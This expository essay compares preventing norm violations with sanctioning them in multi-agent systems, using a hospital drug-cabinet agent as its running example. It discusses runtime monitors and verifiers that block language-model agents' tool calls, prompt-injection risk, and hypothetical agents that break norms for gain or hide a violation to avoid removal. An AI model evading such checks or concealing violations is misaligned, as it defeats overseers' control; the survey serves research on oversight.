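# Regimentation and regulation of norms in multi-agent systems: preventing violations or sanctioning them

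## Norms, violations and the two designs

A normative multi-agent system is a group of interacting agents, human or software, together with explicit norms about how they ought to behave. Common examples are online marketplaces, hospital information systems and virtual organisations. A norm is an obligation, a prohibition or a permission, and it holds whether or not the agents comply with it. The designer can pursue compliance in two ways. Regimentation means building the system so that an agent cannot violate the norm. Regulation means leaving violations possible and influencing the agents through detection and sanctions. A sanction is a consequence attached to a violation, meant to deter, to compensate or both. Work on this choice draws on computer science, legal theory and deontic logic, the logic of obligation and permission.

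Consider a software agent that runs a hospital medicine cabinet. It takes requests from the wards, opens drawers and keeps the record of what leaves them. Three norms apply to it:

- N1: The agent releases no controlled drug without a doctor's authorisation.
- N2: The agent meets an emergency request within ten minutes.
- N3: If the agent has released a drug without authorisation, it tells the pharmacist at once.

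### What a norm is

*Introduction to Normative Multiagent Systems* (Boella, van der Torre and Verhagen, 2006) takes a norm to be "a principle of right action binding upon the members of a group", rather than an average or a typical pattern, which the word can also mean in ordinary English. Suppose the cabinet agent had authorisation for 98 of its last 100 releases. That figure describes the agent's behaviour and will change with the next release, but N1 stays the same however the agent behaves. Under N1, the two unauthorised releases are violations. If only 20 had been authorised, the other 80 would be violations.

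Meyer and Wieringa, whom Boella and colleagues quote, complained in 1993 that software specifications often just ruled out illegal behaviour, leaving no way to specify what should happen if it occurred anyway. Logrippo (2007), in *Normative Systems*, similarly observes that "forbidden" in computing tends to mean only that the behaviour will not take place. Logrippo's example is a hospital policy that denies the accounting department access to the health history in a patient's record. The policy's wording allows programmers to implement it as a rule that blocks the request or as one that penalises the employee who makes it.

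*The Norm Implementation Problem in Normative Multi-Agent Systems*, by Grossi, Gabbay and van der Torre, studies how a designer can get agents to comply with norms that have already been chosen. For example, a library may oblige readers to return books within three weeks. It decides separately to fine late readers and ban them from further borrowing, and it can change these penalties without changing the obligation.

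N1 is a prohibition, and N2 is an achievement obligation, which requires an agent to bring something about before a deadline. A doctor's authorisation gives the agent a permission. All of these are regulative norms, which concern what agents should do. N1 also depends on a constitutive norm, which defines what counts as what. A doctor's signature in the electronic record counts as authorisation, but the same words typed by a porter do not. Boella and colleagues also describe distributive norms, a type they take from the sociologist Therborn, which allocate rewards, costs and risks. An example would be a hospital rule about which department pays for a missing drug.

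Constitutive norms give some agents institutional power, the power to create facts that an institution recognises. Artikis and Sergot, in *Executable Specification of Open Multi-Agent Systems*, distinguish this power from permission and physical capability. They use an older example of a priest whose church forbids marrying a mixed-faith couple unless both promise to raise their children in its religion. If the priest marries them without the promise, the marriage is valid, but the priest may face a reprimand. Similarly, if a junior doctor signs for an opioid against the department's instructions, the signature still counts as authorisation, so the cabinet agent complies with N1 even though the doctor has broken a different norm.

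### Why open systems need norms

A company that writes every agent in a system can try to program the behaviour it wants into each of them, but nobody writes every agent in an open system. Artikis, Sergot and Pitt, in *Specifying Norm-Governed Computational Societies*, call a system open when its members' internal architecture is not public, they need not share a measure of what is good for the whole, and nobody can predict their behaviour and interactions. The cabinet belongs to such a system if the hospital buys the cabinet's agent from one company and the ward agents that send it requests from several others. A ward agent that serves only its own patients has a reason to label a routine request an emergency. The hospital can inspect only the agent's requests, not its reasoning.

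Members of an open system may break its rules by accident or on purpose. Artikis and Sergot analyse NetBill, a protocol for selling digital goods, in which a merchant may oversell the goods and a buyer's payment order may fail to clear, so the protocol needs rules about what the parties ought to do and what happens when they don't. In *Regulated MAS* (2013), Noriega, Chopra and colleagues add conditions that make explicit norms worthwhile: agents enter and leave at will, they act for different people or organisations, and the same kinds of interaction recur. They hold that a one-off encounter does not need regulating. They also treat each software agent as the representative of a principal, a person or organisation responsible for what the agent does.

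Language-model agents now meet in such settings. Ye and Steinhardt (2026), in *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents*, describe agents with diverse goals competing in shared environments, such as marketing agents that post misleading content because they compete for engagement. Only part of the older theory applies to these agents. *In Search of Machine Normativity* (2026) raises the objection that research on normative multi-agent systems presupposes agents whose cognitive mechanisms the experimenter designed, whereas a language model's mechanisms may be unknown to the researcher. This counts against theories of how an agent internalises a norm. It has less force against the approach of Artikis and colleagues, whose specifications refer only to behaviour that an outsider can observe. The choice between regimentation and regulation can also be stated in those terms.

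### Regimentation and regulation

The distinction comes from the philosopher Andrew Jones and the computer scientist Marek Sergot. Their 1993 chapter, *On the Characterisation of Law and Computer Systems*, treats both legal systems and computer systems as normative systems, meaning "interacting agents whose behaviour can usefully be regarded as governed by norms" (quoted in Logrippo). In *On the Rôle of Deontic Logic in the Characterization of Normative Systems*, Jones and Sergot (1995) use the library regulations of Imperial College to illustrate the underlying point that a specification needs some form of deontic logic as soon as it must distinguish explicitly between what ought to be the case and what is the case.

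Noriega and colleagues, who credit Jones and Sergot with the distinction, describe agents under regimentation as "physically" unable to violate a constraint, and agents under regulation as able to violate it but choosing not to.

Under regimentation, N1 is implemented with a locked drawer that opens only when the record holds a doctor's authorisation for that drug and that patient. Without one, the agent's command to open the drawer has no effect. Under regulation, the drawer is unlocked and the agent can release the drug at any time, but a log records each release. A monitor, the component that decides whether a violation has occurred, compares the log with the doctors' authorisations. If it finds a violation, an enforcer imposes the sanction, perhaps by suspending the agent's right to handle controlled drugs.

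Designers can regiment a norm by taking away physical capability, as a lock does, or by taking away institutional power, as Artikis and colleagues show with an automated auction. The auctioneer can block a forbidden bid from being sent, or can redefine a valid bid so that the forbidden one arrives but has no effect. Electronic institutions, platforms whose software offers agents only permitted moves, apply the same idea.

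The restatement by Noriega and colleagues covers somewhat more than detection and sanction. Bench-Capon, in *Transition Systems for Designing and Reasoning about Norms*, retells a case in which two machine gunners must hold off an enemy and each does better by running, whatever the other does. The army can chain the gunners to their guns, which is regimentation, or shoot deserters, which is regulation. It can also train the gunners so that loyalty to their comrades makes them prefer to stay. Training leaves desertion possible, so it fits the wide sense of regulation, but it requires neither a monitor nor a sanction. Much of what developers do with language models resembles this training. *Contemporary Agent Technology* (2025) contrasts the explicit, machine-readable norms of earlier multi-agent systems with norms that developers give language-model agents through training and written instructions,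 before any violation has occurred. Such an agent may be unlikely to open the drawer without authorisation, but it still can, so a hospital that relies on it has to decide whether to add a lock or a log.

Researchers dispute whether a norm that nobody can break is a norm at all. Noriega and colleagues compare it to a physical law such as the conservation of energy. Bench-Capon and Modgil (2017), in *Norms and Value Based Reasoning*, cite Jones and Sergot (1992) and liken it to a rule of a game, since the agent's only alternative to complying is to stay out. These comparisons seem right from the agent's side, because a locked drawer leaves it nothing to decide. But the hospital can still judge a faulty lock by N1, and it can replace the lock with a log without changing N1. Grossi and colleagues similarly separate a norm from its implementation, so that a designer can change the method without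 rewriting the norm. On that view, regimentation is a way of implementing a norm, and N1 is a norm under either design.

The literature agrees more on the distinction than on the terms for it. Noriega and colleagues use "regulation" for what Grossi and colleagues call "enforcement". *Governing Governance* (2017), a dissertation on norms that govern other norms, also calls it "enforcement", while *An Agent-Centric Perspective on Norm Enforcement and Sanctions* (2024) uses the combined term "regulated norm enforcement". In *Reasoning about Norms Revision* (2018), "enforcement" covers both regimentation and sanctioning. Bench-Capon uses "enforcement" for the removal of forbidden actions, which is regimentation, and discusses sanctions separately. An "enforced" N1 could therefore mean a locked drawer in one paper and an open drawer with a log in another.

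### States, actions and violations

Grossi and colleagues represent a system as a graph. Each node is a state of the system, and each arrow is an action that takes it from one state to another. Some nodes carry the label viol, which marks them as violation states, states in which an agent has broken some norm. The content of a norm is then a statement of the form

pre → [a]viol

In every state where the condition pre holds, doing a leads to a violation state. N1 becomes

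(controlled drug requested and no authorisation) → [release]viol

The formula places the violation in the graph and leaves open how the designer will keep agents away from it.

Regimentation deletes arrows. If Rₐ is the set of arrows for action a, written as pairs of a starting state w and an end state w′, the regimented system has the smaller set

R′ₐ = Rₐ − {(w, w′) : pre holds at w and viol holds at w′}

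In the cabinet example, regimentation removes the release arrow from every state in which a doctor has not authorised the drug. The new system satisfies pre → [a]⊥, where ⊥ is a contradiction. No state can satisfy a contradiction, so the formula is true only if the agent cannot do a when pre holds. Grossi and colleagues illustrate this with the blocks world, a textbook planning problem in which a robot arm moves blocks one at a time. They start with an arm that can lift whole stacks, then add a norm forbidding this. Regimenting that norm gives the textbook problem again, and someone who saw only the final graph could not tell the prohibition from a limit on what the arm can do.

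Regulation leaves the transition to the violation state in place and changes the agent's payoff for taking it. In the smallest example from Grossi and colleagues, an agent receives a payoff of 1 for the forbidden action and 0 for the permitted one, so it prefers the violation. A sanction that follows every violation and lowers the agent's payoff by more than 1 reverses that preference. They describe the violation state as "irrational" to reach but still reachable, so an agent may enter it anyway.

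With several agents, the arrows stand for joint actions. Bench-Capon's main example has two trains running in opposite directions on circular tracks that share one narrow tunnel. Each train is away from the tunnel, waiting to enter or inside, which gives nine joint states. Each can move or stay idle, so a state has up to four joint actions. If both trains are inside, they crash. The norm forbids either train to stop in the tunnel and forbids the eastbound train to enter unless the westbound train is away. The designer can regiment the norm by removing the arrows for the forbidden actions, so that no path leads to the crash. Regulating it instead means keeping those arrows and adding an agent who can fine the eastbound train, along with the states that follow a fine.

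Grossi and colleagues simplify their models considerably by assuming that agents act in turn, that each action has a single outcome, and that everybody knows what has happened so far. The last assumption favours regulation, because the monitor can then read the label viol directly. In a hospital, the monitor has to infer whether a violation occurred from a log that may be incomplete.

N2 and N3 fit the same form with a little adjustment. For N2, pre is the state in which an emergency request has gone unmet for ten minutes, and waiting any longer leads to a violation. For N3, pre is the state in which the agent has released a drug without authorisation and has not told the pharmacist, and every action except telling the pharmacist leads to a violation. Since one state can violate N1 and another N2, it helps to give each norm its own violation label, viol₁, viol₂ or viol₃.

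A norm conflict occurs when no available action complies with every norm in force. The cabinet agent faces one when an emergency request for a controlled drug reaches the ten-minute limit and no doctor has answered, because releasing the drug violates N1 and waiting violates N2.

A contrary-to-duty obligation is one that comes into force because an agent has violated another norm. N3 is an example, since it applies to the cabinet agent only after a drug has left the drawer in breach of N1.

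## The case for making violations impossible

If the drawer cannot open without a doctor's authorisation, N3 never comes into force. There is no unauthorised release to tell the pharmacist about, no missing opioid to trace and nobody to treat for taking it. Under regulation, the hospital acts only after the drug has left the drawer, when some harms can no longer be repaired. Bandara, Gore and colleagues (2026) make the same point in *Think Before You Act* about audits of language-model agents, which provide accountability but come too late to prevent irreversible actions.

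Regimentation also makes a system easier to predict. The hospital can tell from the lock's rule alone which releases will never happen, whereas with an open drawer it has to estimate how often the agent will break N1 despite the sanction. Grossi and colleagues add that policy makers often favour regimentation because it is conceptually simpler than sanctioning and because agents are bounded reasoners who make mistakes. A sanction does little to prevent honest mistakes, since an agent that confuses two patients does not know it is violating a norm.

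A sanction also deters an agent only if the agent expects to lose more than it gains, and the hospital may not know what a supplier's agent values. The lock works the same way whether the agent is greedy, confused or under an intruder's control. *Behavioral Governance for Autonomous AI Agents* (Kaul, Lan and Gupta, 2026) builds on this point by treating the agent as untrusted and having an outside service judge every action before it runs. The service checks the action against the permissions that the owner delegated to the agent, the owner's rules of conduct and the rules of the site where the agent acts. It applies the strictest verdict, so an approval from one source cannot override a denial from another.

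Finally, a lock needs no enforcer, who might be careless or corrupt and might need watching in turn.

Bandara and colleagues also start from the danger of irreversible acts, but they want the agent to consult the rules in its own reasoning before it acts. Their reason is that people comply more reliably with rules they have internalised than with rules imposed from outside. They concede, however, that a language model may give different answers about the same case on different runs, and that an attacker can mislead it with text planted in its input. Both problems are reasons to keep a check outside the model, even if the model also reasons about the rules.

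### How a system refuses an action

Grossi and colleagues define regimentation as deleting the arrows that lead to violation states. A designer can do this by hand for a small graph, but a running system needs a procedure that has the same effect without listing every state.

Dastani, Grossi and colleagues, in *Normative Multi-Agent Programs and Their Logics*, supply one in a small programming language. Their example is a railway station. A passenger on the platform without a ticket has committed an ordinary violation and pays a fine of 10 euros. A passenger on the train without a ticket would put the system in a state marked viol⊥, a label that they reserve for states the system must never enter. The platform rule is regulation, and the train rule is regimentation. N1 would become a rule of the second kind:

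drug released and no authorisation ⇒ viol⊥

When the cabinet agent tries to release a drug, the system goes through four steps:

1. It checks that the action is possible at all, for example that the drug is in the drawer.
2. It works out what the facts would be after the action.
3. It applies its rules to those facts to see which violations would follow.
4. If viol⊥ is among them, it refuses the action. Otherwise the action takes effect, together with any sanctions for lesser violations.

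A short induction proves that this works. Suppose the first state is free of viol⊥. The system carries out an action only if the next state is free of it too, so no state that the system can reach contains it. Aştefănoaei, Dastani and colleagues (2009), in *On the Semantics and Verification of Normative Multi-Agent Systems*, write the resulting guarantee in temporal logic as

□¬cond

where cond is the condition of the rule and □ means "at every moment". For N1, the formula says that at no moment is a controlled drug out of the drawer without authorisation. The four-step procedure satisfies it automatically. Aştefănoaei and colleagues found that the same procedure does not automatically satisfy the corresponding formula for sanctions, which says that each violation eventually meets with its sanction. Imposing one sanction can change the facts in a way that triggers a further violation rule.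 The guarantee for regimentation is therefore easier to obtain, provided that the system observes every action and controls its effects.

The procedure also assumes that the system can predict an action's result. For actions with uncertain results, Grossi and colleagues describe a variant that checks the condition afterwards and reverses the action if the condition is not met. If a norm forbids throwing a six, the system can let the agent throw the die and cancel the throw if a six comes up. Databases do this when they roll back an update that clashes with another. The hospital could use this method for entries in its records, but not for tablets that have left the building.

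AMELI, a platform for electronic institutions, relies on regimentation alone. The designer specifies the institution's rules in a companion framework called ISLANDER, and AMELI runs as middleware between the agents and the institution. It checks each action an agent submits against the rules and lets through only those that are permitted. In a hospital built this way, the command to release an unauthorised drug would never reach the cabinet. Dastani and colleagues regard the reliance on regimentation as a shortcoming because it reduces the agents' autonomy and the system's flexibility, and they designed their own language to allow violations as well.

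A designer can also let the forbidden act happen but withhold the institutional power that would give it effect. Grossi and colleagues retell an example from the legal philosopher Bulygin, in which a ruler named Rex appoints a Minister. The Minister's commands are as binding as Rex's own, but they cannot change what Rex has commanded or permitted. Rex permits hunting on Saturdays. The Minister then forbids hunting all week, but the ban has no effect on Saturday.

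In the hospital, the records system would receive a signature, check whether the signatory has the power to authorise that drug and, if not, only file the message. If a cabinet agent signed an authorisation for itself, the drawer would stay shut and the hospital would have a record of the attempt. This method suits things that exist only because an institution recognises them, such as authorisations, bids and payments. It cannot undo the removal of a tablet, so N1 needs a physical lock as well as a rule about whose signature opens it.

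### Shields for learning agents

Reinforcement learning trains an agent by letting it try actions and giving it a numerical reward for the results. Such an agent is likely to try a forbidden action at some point. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017), Alshiekh and colleagues proposed preventing this with a shield, a component that blocks or replaces an action that could lead to a violation. The shield can give the agent a list of safe actions at each step, or it can check the agent's choice and replace it if and only if it is unsafe. Either way, the designer needs at least an abstract model of the environment in advance, covering what matters for safety.

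A shield usually looks further ahead than the four-step procedure. *Dynamic Shielding for Reinforcement Learning in Black-Box Environments* (2022) defines a safe state as one from which the agent has some strategy for staying within the permitted states forever, whatever the environment does. When the number of states is finite, a designer can find the safe states by repeated deletion. Let W₀ be the set of all states that violate no norm. Each round then keeps only some of them:

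Wₖ₊₁ = the states in Wₖ where at least one action is certain to keep the agent in Wₖ

When a round deletes nothing, the remaining set W holds exactly the safe states. The shield allows only the actions that are certain to keep the agent in W, and an agent that starts in W always has at least one such action. The shield removes more arrows than the basic definition does. For example, if an agent on a patch of ice might slide into lava whatever it does next, the shield blocks the step onto the ice, even though standing there violates nothing.

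*Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) demonstrates a current toolkit on a slippery cliff of this kind. Before training starts, the software generates a model of the environment and calculates once the risk that each action will end in lava. It then hides the riskier actions from the learner. In a second environment, an adversary hunts the agent, and the software calculates risk as if the adversary always made its most dangerous move. The user chooses how much risk to tolerate. Any threshold above zero lets some violations through, so such a shield only approximates regimentation. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cites shields for harder settings, in which agents observe only part of their environment, several agents learn together or the environment's dynamics are unknown.

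### Runtime checks on language-model agents

A language-model agent acts on the world through tool calls, structured requests to other programs to run code, send money or open a drawer. Software placed between the model and its tools can refuse a call, much as AMELI refuses an action. Wang, Poskitt and Sun (2025), in *AgentSpec*, provide a language for writing such refusals. Each rule names an event that triggers it, the conditions to check and the response. N1 would look roughly like this:

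```
rule @controlled_release
trigger release_drug
check
  is_controlled_drug
  !has_authorisation
enforce stop
end
```

The exclamation mark means "not". If both conditions hold when the agent is about to call the release tool, AgentSpec ends the task before the call runs. A rule can also substitute a predefined action, refer the decision to a person or make the model reconsider. Only stopping and substitution are regimentation in the strict sense, because a person may approve the violation and reconsideration leaves the outcome to the model.

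Wang and colleagues tested hand-written rules on three kinds of agent. A coding agent received 750 risky instructions and tried to run code for 422 of them. The rules flagged 333 of those programs. They flagged none of the 58 programs in two categories, where the agent's code did not contain the flaw that the instruction asked for. They flagged 91% of the rest, but only 3 of the 25 programs in the side-channel vulnerability category. Human inspectors then judged 58 of the flagged programs harmless and let them run.

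The second agent controlled a robot arm in a household. Without rules, it carried out between 15% and 79% of the dangerous instructions in nine of the ten hazard categories, and none in the tenth. With rules, it carried out none in any category. Its success on safe tasks fell from 58.62% to 54.26%. One rule, which allowed pouring only onto objects on an approved list, accounted for 96 of the 250 dangerous cases. The third agent drove a simulated car and obeyed the traffic rules in all eight test scenarios. Checking a rule took under three milliseconds, while a typical coding or household task took 10 to 25 seconds.

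How well these rules worked depended on who wrote them. When Wang and colleagues had OpenAI's o1 model write them instead, the car broke the law in three of the eight scenarios. One household rule banned all pouring, even for watering plants, while another did not prohibit putting a kettle full of wine on a hot stove. Models have improved a great deal since o1. In *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code*, Mondl, Maisel and colleagues (2026) use one language-model component to draft formal rules from written policies and another to criticise the drafts. On a benchmark for medical agents, their rules covered substantially more of the written policy than the hand-coded rules of earlier work.

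The survey *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026) rates runtime monitors such as AgentSpec as the best combination of practicality and demonstrated safety gains, but notes that their guarantees extend only one or a few steps ahead. *Soteria* (He, Desai and colleagues, 2026) instead checks the whole plan before the agent acts. The model writes its plan as a graph of tool calls and conditions, and a program verifier tries to prove that every path through the graph obeys the policy and that the plan cannot get stuck. For instance, one airline rule requires that before cancelling any reservation, the agent has checked that reservation and found that the passenger has not yet flown. N1 similarly requires a doctor's authorisation before every release.

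Since the agent may depart from its plan, a monitor also checks each call and blocks any that would violate the policy. The agent can then use the plan to finish the task another way. He and colleagues compared Soteria with AgentSpec and other checks on 207 tasks, using four language models. The table gives results for Claude Opus 4.6, which completed the most tasks under Soteria. The first figure is the percentage of tasks it completed without a violation, and the figure in brackets is the percentage in which it committed no violation, whether or not it finished.

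| Method | Airline service | Retail service | Files and documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| No checks | 52.0 (82.0) | 46.5 (87.7) | 11.6 (55.8) |
| AgentSpec | 56.0 (86.0) | 37.7 (88.6) | 9.3 (46.5) |
| Soteria | 88.0 (100) | 90.4 (100) | 18.6 (100) |

The other three models also committed no violations under Soteria, and the blocking was essential to this result. In airline tests, two of the smaller models still committed 12 and 22 violations when they had verified plans but no monitor. Adding the monitor brought both figures to zero.

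The score of 100% is based on violations of the same formulas that the monitor enforces, so it shows that the blocking worked, but not whether the formulas captured everything the airline wanted. He and colleagues wrote between 24 and 41 formulas for each set of tasks, and corrected or added some while auditing the results. Strict enforcement also reduced completion of the file and document tasks. Opus finished 18.6% of them under Soteria and 30.2% without checks, though most of those unchecked runs included a violation.

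Other builders may not get the same gains. *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (2026) points out that each of these enforcement systems, including AgentSpec, was introduced with its own benchmark. The paper's own checks, run before an action took effect, made no significant difference on the suite from which Soteria's airline and retail tasks came.

### Guaranteed safe AI

Soteria's proofs hold only if the description of what each tool does is accurate. Guaranteed safe AI applies the same approach to AI systems in general and their effects on the world. As Dalrymple and colleagues set it out in 2024, it requires three components. A world model describes mathematically how the AI system affects its surroundings. A safety specification states which effects are acceptable. A verifier produces a checkable proof that the system meets the specification relative to the world model.

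This is regimentation on a larger scale. The world model replaces the graph, and the specification determines which states are labelled viol. The verifier must show that the AI system will never reach one of those states, or that the probability of its doing so is below a stated limit. The designers do not need to know the system's goals, and they do not plan to punish it. If the proof fails, they do not deploy it. Unlike a lock, which removes arrows from the graph, this method can keep every arrow and rule out any AI system that would take a forbidden one.

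Researchers have made more progress on tools than on world models. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) lists guaranteed safety by design as a research area and describes sound abstractions of physical laws as still hard to construct. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) points to early successes, such as learned models whose error can be measured, but presents world models that agents both learn and verify as a goal for the next generation.

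The largest change of course was in Safeguarded AI, a programme that the British government research funder ARIA began in 2024. The programme originally aimed to build consensus that powerful AI should be deployed only through verified "gatekeepers". In an interview that ARIA (2025) published, the programme's leadership describes halting the selection of a team for its machine-learning strand and widening the work on verification tools to cover software and hardware. In *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's revised thesis of May 2026, Ammann explains that AI had advanced faster than expected and that timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely. The programme moved £18 million from training models to verification tools, and its first applications are in cybersecurity. The revised plan would still prevent violations in particular systems, such as an electricity grid's controls,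 but it no longer assumes that every powerful AI system will be deployed through a gatekeeper.

### The objection from law

Some legal scholars object to unbreakable rules on principle. If a driver speeds to get an injured child to hospital, a court can decide afterwards that the driver was right, or that the law needs an exception. If the car cannot exceed the limit, the driver cannot make that choice and the court has no case to judge. Diver (2022), in *Digisprudence*, argues that code can impose "computational legalism" on people, an extreme form of following rules without reflection. Code applies its rules immediately, leaves no room for interpretation and is often hard to inspect or change. Private companies write much of it without the procedures that bind a legislature. Diver therefore wants software that regulates people to give them choice, delay, transparency and oversight, and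 above all a way to contest what it does.

The same complaint applies to the cabinet's lock. A nurse may know that the doctor authorised the drug by telephone and that the record is out of date, but that knowledge cannot open the lock. The complaint still applies even though N1 addresses a software agent with no rights of its own, because the patient waiting for the drug does have rights.

Defenders of regimentation can reply that some acts should leave no room for judgment. An appeal is useful when the decision can still be put right, as when a court refunds a fine, but it cannot undo a fatal dose dispensed by a hospital's agent. People can still argue about a rule before developers build it into the system, and Diver also holds that the test of legitimacy belongs at the design stage. Some designs also involve people when a decision is made or afterwards. AgentSpec can refer a case to a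 person, and Kaul and colleagues attach a signed receipt to each decision so that an outsider can check which version of which rule produced it.

According to Ammann, no one has yet worked out how the people affected by a specification can help set it, or which institutions could keep it open to challenge.

The reply is convincing for acts that the designer is confident no circumstances would justify. Dispensing a fatal dose is plausibly one. The reply is less convincing for N1, because it is easy to imagine an emergency in which a hospital would want the drawer to open without a signature.

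## The case for detecting and sanctioning violations

If the hospital leaves the drawer unlocked and relies on the log, the cabinet agent can open it in such an emergency. Suppose a patient is in severe pain, the only doctor on duty is in surgery, and nobody else can sign. The agent releases the morphine, and the monitor records a violation of N1. The hospital later decides whether the agent was right, and N1 still applies to the next request.

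### Why leave violations possible

Policy makers like regimentation partly because agents make mistakes. Grossi and colleagues point out that policy makers make mistakes too, because they have to write norms for circumstances they are unsure of. When a norm is backed by a sanction instead, the agent can still decide how to deal with a situation the policy makers failed to foresee. According to Grossi and colleagues, most people prefer sanctions when the legal system is reliable.

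Sometimes breaking a norm is the best thing an agent can do. Grossi and colleagues give the example of Admiral Nelson, who defied an order and defeated the Spanish fleet. He became a hero, but he would have been court-martialed if he had lost. A designer can also program a system to judge violations after they happen. In a program from *An Agent-Centric Perspective on Norm Enforcement and Sanctions*, an agent called Alice has three seconds to complete a task. Missing the deadline is always a violation, but the system issues a fine only if there was no emergency. An enforcer with discretion could also excuse a violation for a reason that no rule listed.

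In an open system, the designer may have little choice but to sanction violations rather than prevent them. Noriega and colleagues give the example of ordinary commerce, where nobody can stop a seller from keeping the buyer's money and shipping nothing. The buyer and seller can only sign a contract and rely on a third party to enforce it. Similarly, the hospital cannot force another company's ward agent to label requests honestly, but it can compare the labels with the patients' notes and charge the company for false labels.

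A designer can also learn from violations which norms need changing. *Reasoning about Norms Revision* describes a road 10 kilometres long with a speed limit of 15 km/h and a fine of €10,000. The designer wants no car to spend more than 35 minutes on the road, but a car that obeys the limit needs 40. If the monitor stores each violation with its circumstances, the designer can see from the records that cars meet the objective only when they break the limit. The designer can then raise the limit to 20 km/h, apply it only in heavy traffic or cut the fine to €5. If every car had a device that capped its speed at 15 km/h, the designer would see that the cars were late but would have no record of what happens at 20 km/h.

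Turning such records into better norms is hard to automate. In *The Complexity of Data-Driven Norm Synthesis and Revision*, Dell'Anna, Alechina and colleagues (2021) prove that constructing a suitable norm from recorded behaviour is NP-complete, as is finding the suitable norm closest to the existing one. This means that no known method solves every large case of either problem quickly. People can still read the log and propose changes, as hospital staff do after an incident.

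All these arguments assume that agents break norms mainly when they have a good reason. Regulation also leaves agents able to break norms for bad reasons, so the case for it depends on whether sanctions can discourage those violations.

### Perfect enforcement

In the simplest model, a sanction follows every violation without fail. Grossi and colleagues call this perfect enforcement. The designer changes only the payoffs. Let Max(i) be the highest payoff that agent i can get in any final state where it has committed a violation. The designer then makes sure that at least one final state without a violation gives the agent a payoff x such that

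x > Max(i)

A fine can do this by lowering Max(i), and a reward for compliance can do it by raising x. In their small game, violating originally yields 1 and complying yields 0, and perfect enforcement swaps the two payoffs.

A payment system comes close to this if it deducts a fee automatically whenever an account is overdrawn. Most sanctions are less certain, because a monitor has to notice the violation and somebody has to act on it.

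### The arithmetic of deterrence

Suppose the cabinet agent's supplier rates it by the number of requests it serves, so that an unauthorised release is worth a gain g to the agent. The monitor catches a violation with probability p, and a violation it catches costs the agent a sanction s. On average, a violation then costs the agent p·s. An agent that cares only about its average payoff will comply if

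p·s > g

With g = 10 and p = 0.2, the sanction must exceed 50. Stigler's *The Optimum Enforcement of Laws* (1974) uses the same first approximation, in which a $1,000 fine with a one-in-ten chance of conviction deters as much as a sure loss of $100.

Monitors also raise false alarms. Perhaps a doctor's signature ends up in the wrong patient's file, and the monitor treats a proper release as a violation. Let q be the probability that an agent suffers the sanction although it complied. Violating now brings the agent g − p·s on average, and complying brings it −q·s. Complying is better if

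(p − q)·s > g

With q = 0.05, the sanction must exceed 10/0.15, or about 67. With q = 0.15, it must exceed 200. If q equals p, no sanction is large enough, because the agent is equally likely to be sanctioned whether or not it violates the norm.

Polinsky and Shavell (2008), in *law, public enforcement of*, a survey of the economics of law enforcement, derive a version of this condition that separates detection from judgment. They conclude that mistaken acquittals and mistaken convictions both weaken deterrence. Rizzolli and Stanca (2012) point out that the two errors do equal damage in this standard theory, although many people would much rather free a guilty person than convict an innocent one. False alarms also penalize agents that comply. With q = 0.05 and a sanction of 67, a compliant agent loses more than 3 on average each time it handles a request. A supplier that earns less than that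 per request will withdraw even a compliant agent from the hospital.

A monitor is more likely to catch an agent that violates a norm repeatedly. If an agent violates a norm n times and each violation has the same independent chance p of detection, the chance of detecting at least one is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. For p = 0.2 and ten violations, that is about 89%. A hospital that suspends an agent after its first proven violation will therefore catch most habitual offenders, though several drugs may go missing before it does.

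The same arithmetic can also price violations by the harm they do. If a violation does harm h, Polinsky and Shavell show that the best fine is h/p, assuming p is fixed and agents are risk-neutral. Suppose an unauthorised release does harm worth 30. With p = 0.2, the fine is 150 and the agent pays 30 on average, so it will release the drug only if it gains more than 30. Unlike a lock, a fine set this way deters only the violations whose harm exceeds their benefits.

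This argument is weakest on the question of whose benefits count. Stigler objects to counting an offender's gains, asking what evidence there is that society values what a murderer or an arsonist gets from the crime. Similarly, a patient's pain relief is a reason to open the cabinet drawer, but a better rating for the supplier's agent is not. A fine of h/p produces justified violations only if the agent's own payoff includes the patient's relief. Otherwise the hospital does better to set the sanction high enough to deter violations and excuse genuine emergencies separately.

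### Why the largest sanction is not the best

Monitoring costs money, while a large fine costs little more to impose than a small one. The economist Gary Becker therefore argued in 1968 that the state should set fines as high as possible and save on detection. In the cabinet example, the hospital could cut p from 0.2 to 0.02 and raise the sanction from just over 50 to just over 500 without changing the average sanction per violation.

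Stigler answers that punishments also affect which crime an offender chooses. A thief who will lose a hand for taking $5 might as well take $5,000. Economists call the incentive to choose the lesser crime marginal deterrence. Grossi and colleagues make the same point about software agents. If sanctions are too high, nothing is left to deter an agent from further violations after its first.

Suppose the hospital imposes the harshest sanction, permanent removal, on any agent that breaks N1. An agent that has made one unauthorised release then faces no greater sanction for making a second. It also has a strong reason to break N3, which is meant to limit the damage, because telling the pharmacist would lead to its removal.

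The usual remedy is to make sanctions rise with the harm. *A Note on Optimal Deterrence When Individuals Choose Among Harmful Acts* shows that a steeper rise encourages offenders who are not deterred altogether to choose less harmful acts. The result assumes that every act carries the same risk of detection. Polinsky and Shavell add that the state can make detection more likely for more harmful acts, for example by assigning more police to kidnappings in which the victim is killed.

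Grading sanctions also has a drawback. If the hospital's worst sanction takes 60 from an agent and deterring an unauthorised release requires more than 50, the sanction for anything worse can be less than 10 higher. The hospital can lower the first sanction and tolerate more small violations, or pay for better monitoring. Raising p from 0.2 to 0.5 would lower the sanction needed for the first violation to just over 20.

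### What sanctions are for

The calculations so far concern deterrent sanctions, which are meant to discourage future violations. Noriega and colleagues distinguish these from sanctions that compensate whoever suffered from the violation, which they call "retribution", though that word more often means punishment. The two purposes can require different amounts. If a missing ampoule costs the hospital 8, a payment of 8 compensates it. But with g = 10 and p = 0.2, that sanction would hardly deter the agent, which would pay only 1.6 per violation on average.

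An agent can also compensate for a violation by repairing it. *Linking sanctions to norms in practice* (Mellema and Dignum, 2022) describes a plaza where littering is forbidden. Dropping rubbish activates a second norm, which requires the person to pick it up within a certain time. The person is fined only if they don't. The hospital could similarly give the cabinet agent an hour to obtain a doctor's signature for a drug it has already released, and charge the supplier only if no doctor will sign.

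A reputational sanction works by changing what other agents expect of the violator. If the hospital publishes each agent's record of violations, wards may send their requests to other agents, and other hospitals may decline to buy the violator. The hospital can impose this sanction even if it cannot take anything from the violator, which is useful when the violator belongs to someone else.

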